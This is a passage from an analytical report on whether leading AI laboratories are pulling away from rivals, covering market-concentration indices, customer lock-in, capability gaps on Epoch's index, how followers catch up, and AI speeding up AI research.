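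The arithmetic for the physical layers is correct. For instance, shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent for the three memory makers give exactly 4,174. But the indices for packaging and for processing cobalt, rare earths and graphite are just the leader's share squared, so they add no information beyond that share. The indices also mix companies with countries. TSMC is one company, whereas China's 90 percent of rare-earth processing may belong to many competing companies. An index of 8,100 therefore means that one firm could raise its prices in packaging, but that one government could stop exports in rare earths.

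The figures for models need more caution. An index of 1,150 on OpenRouter corresponds to about nine equal providers. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed to make switching easy, and its data don't include people who use ChatGPT in its own app. The shares also measure use, not spending. Chinese models had about 66 percent of use in July 2026 and American models 33 percent. If the American models cost five times as much for the same amount of use, American developers would have received about 71 percent of the money.

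Akimitsu calculates the figure of 490 for developers by counting model releases, 164 of them in 2025. The figure corresponds to about twenty organisations with equal shares, but a laboratory that publishes ten modest models counts ten times as much as one that publishes a single model far ahead of the rest. The index therefore mostly shows that many organisations release models, and it would barely change if one of them began to pull ahead.

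When Akimitsu groups the releases by nationality, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, apparently because the United States and China are displacing all other countries. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48 percent) and American ones released 68 (41 percent). Those two shares alone contribute 3,985 to the index. Even if a single third country had released all the other models, the index would have been below 4,200.

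More than half of the reported rise therefore comes from the 2026 figure, which Akimitsu based on only 23 models and calls provisional. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives an index of 5,539 is sixteen, six and one among three countries. If three of the sixteen had come from the second country instead, the index would have been 4,745. The full-year figures show releases becoming more concentrated in two countries, but not one country taking over.

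#### A 99 percent share that others could undo

Gallium, a metal used in chips, shows that a large market share isn't necessarily durable. China produces 99 percent of the world's supply, nearly as large a share as ASML has of its machines. But gallium occurs wherever bauxite does, and Western refineries that already process about a third of the world's alumina, which is made from bauxite, recover almost none of the gallium. To do so, they would need extra equipment but no new mines. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production.

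Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to make gallium, but stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. China's dominance has lasted because nobody thought ending it was worth the cost. ASML's dominance in chip lithography machines is harder to end because rivals lack its know-how.

The usual price test would also understate gallium's importance. Akimitsu uses the standard result that the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium accounted for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.01 percent. But a chipmaker can't make the chip at all without gallium. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

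Antitrust authorities can act against foreign companies that sell in their territory, and the leading seller of AI accelerators, Nvidia, is American. Akimitsu's argument that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control is therefore too strong for the layers that companies control. But Akimitsu is right in the practical sense that no authority can create a second ASML by ordering it.

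### What stops customers from leaving

Market share is more likely to last if customers find it hard to leave. Someone can switch chatbots in a few minutes, but may need much longer to replace an AI agent, a system that acts for its user by sending emails, making bookings or buying things. Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026) that agents could help AI companies keep customers from leaving in a way that models alone have not. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

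Lock-in can begin before a customer makes a choice. Many people use the default assistant, such as the one that opens when they press a button on their phone, and never look at the alternatives. Payments for default placement were central to the American case against Google over search. Bundling works on people who already pay for something else. Von Thun's examples are Google's Gemini with Search and Android, Meta's Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft's Copilot with Office. A company that already has Copilot may not want to pay for a second assistant, even a slightly better one.

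Switching to another agent also gets harder the longer someone uses the first one. After a year, an agent may have a record that its user hates early flights and always queries one supplier's invoices, and a new agent would start without that record. The user would also have to reconnect email, calendar and bank accounts, and a business would have to test whether the new agent handled its records safely. The owner of a platform can make switching harder still by restricting rivals' access, which von Thun says the large technology companies already do.

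Analysts could measure lock-in in at least three ways:

- **Multi-homing** means using rival products side by side. If most users of one assistant also use another every week, they can leave easily. With agents, the more telling figure is how many people have given two of them access to the same accounts.
- **Churn** is the share of customers who leave in a given period. If 3 percent leave each month, 69 percent of the original customers remain after a year. Low churn may mean that customers are trapped, but it may also mean that they are happy.
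- **Retention after a price rise** helps to tell trapped customers from happy ones, especially if a similar product is available for less. If 3 percent leave in a normal month and 5 percent leave after the rise, the rise drove away about 2 percent. Annual contracts can delay departures, so the count has to continue until they expire.

Another test is how many customers leave when a rival releases a clearly better product. This matters more than market share for identifying lasting dominance, because a lead that ends when someone builds a better model is not self-reinforcing.

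Customer lock-in is most dangerous when only the leader has it, because lock-in at rivals can stop a lead from growing. In Sytsma's flywheel test, a lead grows if learning from deployment (β) times quality-driven deployment (ρ) exceeds the product of the two gaps' decay rates. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.15 and both gaps decay at 0.2 a year. Then βρ is 0.0225 and the product of the decay rates is 0.04, so the lead fades. If lock-in halves the decay rate of the deployment gap, the product of the decay rates falls to 0.02 and the lead grows. But if rivals' customers are also locked in, fewer of them will move to the leader when its product improves. If this halves ρ, βρ falls to about 0.011 and the lead fades again.

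#### The data that exist

Most public figures on chatbot use are totals reported by the companies themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. These totals can't be converted into market shares, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in the monthly total but in only one of the weekly totals, and someone who uses both apps counts twice. The totals are also a year old, and neither measures how many users leave or how users would respond to a price increase.

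For coding tools, the best evidence is how quickly the leader has changed. The economics writer Noah Smith judged in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (Noahpinion, April 2026) that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue or soon would, mainly by selling coding agents to businesses. OpenAI's better-known consumer brand didn't carry over to that market. Customers who moved to Anthropic that quickly could presumably leave again, unless the newer agents have become more deeply embedded in their work, which revenue alone can't show.

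The theoretical case for lock-in is strongest for personal agents, but it has the least evidence behind it. Most of the products von Thun names had been out for only a few months when he wrote. He gives no figures for retention or multi-homing, and he acknowledges that the market is still competitive. Researchers can use his argument to decide what to measure, and the first useful test will come when a popular agent raises its price or falls behind a rival.

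### Does data from users entrench the leader?

In its investment research report *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), Morningstar expects "data-and-product flywheels" to protect the leading laboratories, though it says the laboratories' advantages are not yet fully formed. In these flywheels, use improves models and better models attract more use. Morningstar presents this loop as its view of how these businesses work, but does not compare models trained with and without user data.

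For the loop to entrench a leader, the extra data must keep improving the model, rivals must lack a good substitute, and the improvement must bring in more users. To see why the last condition matters, suppose every tenfold increase in usage data removes a fifth of a model's errors. If the leader has ten times as many users as its rival, its model makes 80 errors for every 100 the rival's makes. If both companies double their users, the ratio is still 80 to 100. The leader stays ahead, but its lead grows only if its better model also takes users from the rival.

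Recent cases make it unlikely that the number of users alone decides which AI companies lead. Meta can put its assistant in front of everyone who uses WhatsApp or Instagram, yet in April 2026 Noahpinion described it as one of two companies that had recently been at or near the frontier but seemed unable to keep up. Anthropic, meanwhile, gained on OpenAI without a comparable consumer business. There are only a few such cases, and the companies also differed in talent, money and management, so this evidence can't give a value for β.

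A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. A casual conversation rarely shows whether the chatbot's answer was right, but a coding agent can test within minutes whether its program runs. A company that sees millions of these attempts, including the failures, may learn things that are hard to learn elsewhere. This could help explain Anthropic's rise, but so could better research or an earlier decision to focus on business customers.

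Rivals can also copy some of what a leader's model has learned by training their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Morningstar attributes the strong performance of Chinese open-weight models partly to large-scale distillation. If user data improve the leader's answers, a rival that trains on those answers gets part of the benefit without having the users. The leader could limit this by restricting access to its best model, but it would then lose some of the customers whose data improved the model.

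### Interchangeable products or a market that tips?

In December 2025, Smith wondered whether AI would become a vitally important business with low profits, like airlines or solar power. Furman similarly called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive". If this is right, a large market share is worth little, because customers can buy nearly the same thing elsewhere.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. Morningstar disagrees with it, but lists three signs of a commodity market that worry investors: the capabilities of different models are converging, the price of a given level of capability has collapsed since 2023, and customers on third-party platforms can switch models with almost no effort. Morningstar answers that demand is growing faster than the cost of training and research, and that leaders save money through experience and bulk discounts on compute. Such savings would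 keep a leader profitable even if its product were no better than its rivals', but they don't show that its lead will grow.

By April 2026, Smith had become more worried about concentration. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to him to dominate the business of making and renting out models. He also thought their profits might last because of cybersecurity, the field that Furman treats as an exception. He argued that a bank attacked with a powerful model needs an equally good one to defend itself, and he expected similar contests in financial trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention. He acknowledged that trailing competitors might still catch up, particularly if progress slowed.

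Arms races between customers might lead them to pay a great deal for the best model, but that doesn't secure the leading company's position. A bank that must have the best defence has a strong reason to switch suppliers as soon as a rival offers a better model. Arms races would help to entrench the leader only if the extra revenue paid for research that rivals couldn't match, or if the leader chose who could use its best model.

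Smith described two giants, but three months later no provider had even a fifth of the activity in the OpenRouter data. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Smith was thinking about revenue and the capabilities of the best models, while OpenRouter records how much people use every model, including cheap ones. Smith's measures are more relevant to identifying a supercompetitor, since revenue pays for the next model.

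Economists who expect a few firms to dominate the market usually base their argument on costs. Korinek and Vipra's 2025 paper on AI market structure, which Akimitsu calls the most rigorous economic work on the model layer, finds economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, that is $100 per user with 100 million users, but $10 per user with a billion. The same model can also write software and answer medical questions, so a company that serves many fields can spread the cost further than a specialist can. As in Sutton's work on sunk costs, the likely result is a few large firms, or just one if no rival can raise enough money to match its scale.

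At Yale University on 12 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that the advantage of AI leaders "may prove to be unprecedented" (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market* reported this remark and his point about economies of scale and scope. According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, he also said that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models.

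Barr worries that a few companies might come to dominate the sale of AI, and that large businesses in other industries might use AI to take market share from small ones. The second could happen even if dozens of companies sold AI, so growing concentration in retail, for example, would be poor evidence of a supercompetitor among AI laboratories.

He also noted that businesses' use of AI is still limited. This makes today's market shares weaker evidence of lasting dominance. If only a fifth of eventual customers have chosen a supplier, a company with 60 percent of those customers has won 12 percent of the eventual market. Customers who have yet to choose may care more about price or reliability than the early ones did.

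Much of the disagreement becomes clearer when we ask separately whether models are interchangeable and how much it costs to enter the market. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines the answers into four scenarios. In the first, models are cheap to build and hardly differ, like medicines whose patents have expired. In the second, models hardly differ but cost so much to build that only giant companies can sell them, as with crude oil. In the third, many specialised models have lasting advantages in their own fields. In the fourth, "Big AI", models differ and each generation costs more than the last, so a few companies earn high profits.

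Furman argues that customers can switch easily, which suggests that the products are interchangeable, while Korinek and Vipra argue that economies of scale make entry expensive. Both can be right, in which case the market would resemble the one for crude oil, with few sellers and little customer loyalty. Gahntz thinks that only one of four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the valuations of today's laboratories, and that the suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four. Even in Big AI, several firms share the profits. None of the four scenarios requires a supercompetitor, so evidence that the market is tipping towards a few sellers does not yet show that one of them is pulling away from the others.

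Fierce competition could also concentrate a market. If companies borrow heavily and then can't charge enough to repay their debts, many will fail at once. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The merger thresholds would then apply, and the index might jump by hundreds of points in a year. The survivors would hold their position because they had enough cash when others ran out, even if their own AI had stopped improving.

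## How far ahead are the leading models, and how quickly do rivals catch up?

A company can have a large market share without having better AI than its rivals, so anyone looking for a self-reinforcing lead has to measure the technology gap separately. Three common measures are the difference in test scores, the time a rival takes to match the leader, and the number of tasks that only the leader's model can do.

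These measures can give different results for the same two companies. Suppose a leader releases a model on 1 January that scores 156 on a test, up from 150. On 1 May, a rival releases a model that scores 151. The leader passed 151 on 1 January, so the rival is four months and five points behind. If the leader releases a model that scores 163 the next day, the rival is 12 points behind, but its lag in time is still about four months. A customer whose work needs only 145 points would see no difference between the two companies on either day.

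### How the main index works

Single tests don't stay useful long enough to track a lead over several years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task and their scores no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to avoid this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which adapts a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with results for 264 models.

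Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model should score 50 percent when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three from test results alone. It sets the scale by fixing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between ECI scores are meaningful.

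How many more tasks a leading model can solve than its rival depends partly on the benchmark's slope, which measures how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. As a model's capability score rises from 140 to 150, its expected benchmark score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. Out of every 100 tasks, a model with this ten-point lead can therefore solve at least 47 that its rival can't on ARC-AGI, and at least 20 on WeirdML.

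A lead on the index can also be converted into a difference in time horizon. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. On that basis, a model with an eight-point lead could handle tasks about three times as long, though the relationship may have changed since the launch.

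A gap in points can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At 14 or 15 points a year, a four-month lag should equal about five points.

Small differences on the index deserve little weight. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate of the open-weight lag, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, with a 90 percent interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The width of that interval is equivalent to nine months of progress. Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. Epoch put the frontier at 166 in September 2026, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now puts it at 174. A rise of eight points in about a quarter of a year would be more than twice the usual pace. The scale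 has probably shifted, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change of statistical method on 4 November, and Globaia gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, down from 126 in Epoch's earlier data.

### How often the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

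In some of those changes in the lead, a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Globaia counts 12 changes between laboratories since March 2023, or about one every four months. That figure is more useful for judging whether one company is pulling away.

The leading models were still close in late 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a gap equal to less than two months of progress. Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In November, each of the three largest American laboratories could claim first place on some measure. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*; Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*), and OpenAI responded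 with GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) then tested both models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

| Test, November 2026 | Leader | Next, among the models compared | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | PYMNTS |
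| FrontierSWE v2, coding | Claude Fable 5.2 (69.9%) | GPT-6 Astra (65.5%) | Hindustan Times |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | Gemini 4 Carbon (53.9%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (51.4%) | Hindustan Times |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional work | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2, 5.5 points behind | IBTimes UK, from OpenAI |
| GDPx, high-value professional tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra, though weak at software engineering | not given | Kan and colleagues |

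Rapid turnover in first place is good evidence that no single laboratory has pulled away from all the others, but it is little help in judging whether laboratories outside the leading group are keeping up. Three companies could trade first place every seven weeks while all three moved further ahead of a fourth.

A model can also rank first without being able to do a job its rivals can't. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

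### The gap to open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so their lag behind the leading models shows how long a leader's capabilities take to become available to almost everybody. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about seven points, in October 2025, and at four months, or eight points, in May 2026. The later estimate covers the period since January.

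The eight-point gap doesn't match the four-month lag, because at 14 points a year, eight points should take nearly seven months. This is probably partly because leaders advance in jumps, as in the example of the two companies. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same mismatch on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already nine points higher on that scale.

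Epoch's scores also give a rough estimate of China's lag. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the May data, was released on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher. The best American model available that day was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi, equivalent to just over five months. Three days later, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8 points, or between six and seven months, without any slowdown by Chinese developers.

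A follower with enough money can get closer to the leaders. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, a level Anthropic and OpenAI had reached only two months earlier.

More specialised tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and by about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (September). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model in Epoch's cyber comparison, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, so six to seven months is also the newest estimate of China's lag in cyber capabilities, unless a closed Chinese model is better.

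These figures do not show that the lag grew from three months to seven, because the cyber and furniture estimates have no earlier results on the same tests for comparison. The general index does allow a comparison, and its lag rose from three months to four. But that rise is small relative to the uncertainty in each model's score, and one well-timed release could reverse it.

The lag may also matter less commercially than it seems. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025.

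### How followers catch up

Rivals can catch up most easily by using published methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later. Leading laboratories now reveal much less about how they train their models, but several Chinese developers publish both their models and their methods, so followers can still learn from one another.

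Secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months later. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it was the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. One likely reason for the shorter delay is that rivals could see from o1-preview which approach worked.

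Distillation can begin on the day the leader starts selling access, because the follower needs only the leading model's answers to train its own. To hinder this, leaders can ban suspicious accounts, hide the reasoning behind an answer or sell only to approved customers. Restricting sales is the most effective of these measures, because a follower without access to the model can't collect its answers.

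Epoch's data suggest that catching up can take little compute. Less than five months after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within one point of it, with under 1 percent of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Distillation, better methods or training aimed at the tests may each explain part of this. Epoch labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

Staff who leave take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed approaches, which papers rarely report. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year. Meta moved faster, rebuilding its AI laboratory in the summer of 2025, partly by hiring researchers from rivals, and producing Muse Spark by the following April. Meta also had plenty of money and data centres, so hiring alone doesn't explain its speed. Leading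 firms use high pay and company shares to retain staff, but in California, where many of these firms are based, the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Theft could be the fastest way to catch up. A rival that copied a model's parameters would have the leader's current model immediately, given enough chips to run it, but might not be able to build the next one. Stolen designs and code take longer to use but may help more with building later models. Public evidence is too thin to estimate how much time theft has saved any rival, because victims may not notice it or may choose not to disclose it. In a prosecution that began in 2024, American authorities accused a former Google engineer of copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

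All these routes operate at once, so a four-month lag doesn't show how much each contributes. A partial test is whether followers take longer to match abilities that leaders don't sell freely, as they should if they depend heavily on distillation. The longer lag in cyber capabilities fits this prediction, but cyber tasks may be harder to copy for other reasons.

### How public rankings can understate a lead

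A public ranking can't include a model that outsiders can't use. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. An analysis by Epoch, quoted in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31*, found that the model was seven months ahead of past trends at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). Epoch was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because the model's users probably also spent much more on looking for them.

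Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, describing it as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers still could not evaluate the unrestricted version, Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards redirected about 8 percent of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to an older model. If Fable 5 would have solved 70 percent of those tasks and the older model solved 50 percent, the substitution lowered Fable 5's overall result by 1.6 percentage points. That loss is small, but it would be concentrated in sensitive fields, where a lead might matter most.

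OpenAI has made similar choices. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so the test can't measure how much further its abilities go. In November, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI was limiting a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Open-weight models also pose cyber risks. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. But exploiting a flaw that a published fix has already revealed is a different task from finding an unknown one.

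OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Outsiders could check the proofs, but not how often the model failed or how much computing each result required.

AI labs know more about their own leads than anyone else. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps an internal version of Epoch's index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared with the public ones.

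Delays before release also distort lead times. If a leader uses a new model internally for one month before releasing it, and rivals match it four months after release, the true lead is five months. If the leader later keeps its models private for five months, the true lead grows to nine months, but the lead measured from public releases is still four. Rivals can keep models private too, and equal delays on both sides would cancel out.

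### How they can overstate one

Saturated tests usually hide differences between models, but they can also exaggerate them. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, Epoch's formula equates a rise from 50 to 52 percent with 0.4 points of capability, but a rise from 96 to 98 percent with 3.4 points, or almost three months of progress. A few flawed questions could cause a two-point difference in scores, and the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of about 40 percent. Epoch adjusts for known errors and combines many tests, which makes its estimates less vulnerable to such flaws than a lead judged from one nearly perfect score.

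The software around a model, which testers call a harness, can affect a test score more than the difference between two models does. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7 percent for the same model on its standard harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Comparing Astra's higher score with a rival's score on the standard harness would credit the model with about 37 percentage points that came from the software.

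Developers' own comparisons need similar care. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that Fable handed off to a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50 percent on the 113, even full marks on the other nine would have raised its average by only 3.7 points and left Astra 1.8 points ahead, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

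OpenAI also said that Astra costs about 5 percent as much per task as Fable. Epoch's index uses each model's best result across settings, so a company can raise its score by letting its model work longer on every task. A lead is weaker evidence of better technology if it depends on spending 20 times as much per task.

Epoch limits this problem by running 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself and taking 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 depend on developers' reports. Epoch also warns of a bias in the other direction, which may make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

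### What divergence would look like

The clearest public sign of divergence would be a lead time that lengthens on several independent measures, such as a general index, new cyber tests and trials of real work. If the second-placed laboratory took two months to match one generation of the leader's models, four months to match the next and seven to match the one after, a lucky release would be unlikely to explain the trend. So far, the public data contain no such series for any laboratory.

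The indices provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Epoch's index and the Artificial Analysis index both use GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, so if both show a longer lag, they may reflect the same evidence. Epoch's index also includes METR's time horizon. Trials such as Hong's complement these indices better, because their tasks come from actual work and developers have had less chance to train for them.

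The observer would also have to measure the lag from when the leader first had a capability, a date that companies seldom publish. Otherwise, a leader that used each model internally for longer before releasing it, perhaps to speed up its own research, could increase its lead while the lag between public releases stayed the same.

If AI progress speeds up, a constant lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability, so even a correctly measured lead time can be falsely reassuring. When the leader and follower both improve by 14 points a year, a four-month lead equals about five points. If both sped up to 42 points a year, the same four months would equal 14 points, and the leader might be able to do many more things that the follower could not.

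## Is AI speeding up the leaders' research more than their rivals'?

AI models now help build their successors. A better model lets researchers test more ideas in a month, so the next one arrives sooner and helps them even more. This loop is the most likely source of a positive λx, the term in Sytsma's equations that makes a technology gap widen by itself. Rivals have the loop too, so it widens the leader's lead only if it speeds up the leader's research more than theirs.

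### How a difference in speed widens a gap

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, with progress measured in months of research at the pace both kept before AI began to help. The follower starts the year at 0 and the leader at 4. The leader's research speed then doubles for a year, so it makes 24 months of progress and finishes at 28.

If the follower's speed never doubles, it finishes the year at 12, and the lead grows from four to 16 months of old-pace progress. The lag in calendar time is shorter, at eight months, because the leader passed 12 at the end of April.

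Now suppose that the follower's speed doubles once it reaches the leader's starting point, because a model that good helps any laboratory equally. The follower gets to 4 at the end of April and makes another 16 months of old-pace progress by the end of December, reaching 20. The lead is now eight months of old-pace progress, but the leader passed 20 at the end of August, so the follower is still four calendar months behind. The gap would stay at four calendar months even if the speed-up kept growing, because a follower that gets the same help at every level reaches each one four months after the leader.

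The calendar lag changes if the help comes earlier or later than that. A follower that can rent the leader's model and doubles its speed after one month finishes 2.5 calendar months behind. One that waits eight months, perhaps because it lacks the computing power to run enough AI agents, finishes six months behind. A leader that sells its best research model may therefore be shortening its own lead.

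### What the laboratories count

Most of the public data show how much work a laboratory hands to AI, and the laboratories collect the data themselves. The figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development.

| Indicator | What it counts | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
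| Code share | Code accepted into Anthropic's software that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code output | Code shipped per engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August) | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
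| Automated research intern | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | reached (September 2026) | OpenAI |
| Agent workdays | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human labour | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | OpenAI |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed because writing code is only part of research. If researchers spend 40 percent of their time on code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the same work takes 64 percent as long, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote code instantly, research would run only about 1.7 times as fast. The slowest remaining step then limits the speed, and at Anthropic that step is already human review of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. When code is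 easier to produce, engineers are also tempted to build things that nobody would have bothered with before.

OpenAI's agent workdays have a similar weakness. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If an agent spends eight hours on a task a person could finish in one, that still counts as a full day. OpenAI also reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments each than at any time since early 2025, but OpenAI acknowledges that they also have much more computing power.

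The R&D Automation Index is a more relevant measure because it tracks who leads the work. But a higher index doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because the quarter of the work that Claude leads may never have been a bottleneck. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection is uncertain because it extends a short data series so far.

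An outside test suggests that the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released better models since.

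Workers' own estimates are also hard to use. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. A controlled experiment should be more reliable, but METR (2026) concluded in February that its latest one no longer gave a trustworthy result, because a growing number of developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the experiment would have underestimated the speed-up.

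### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

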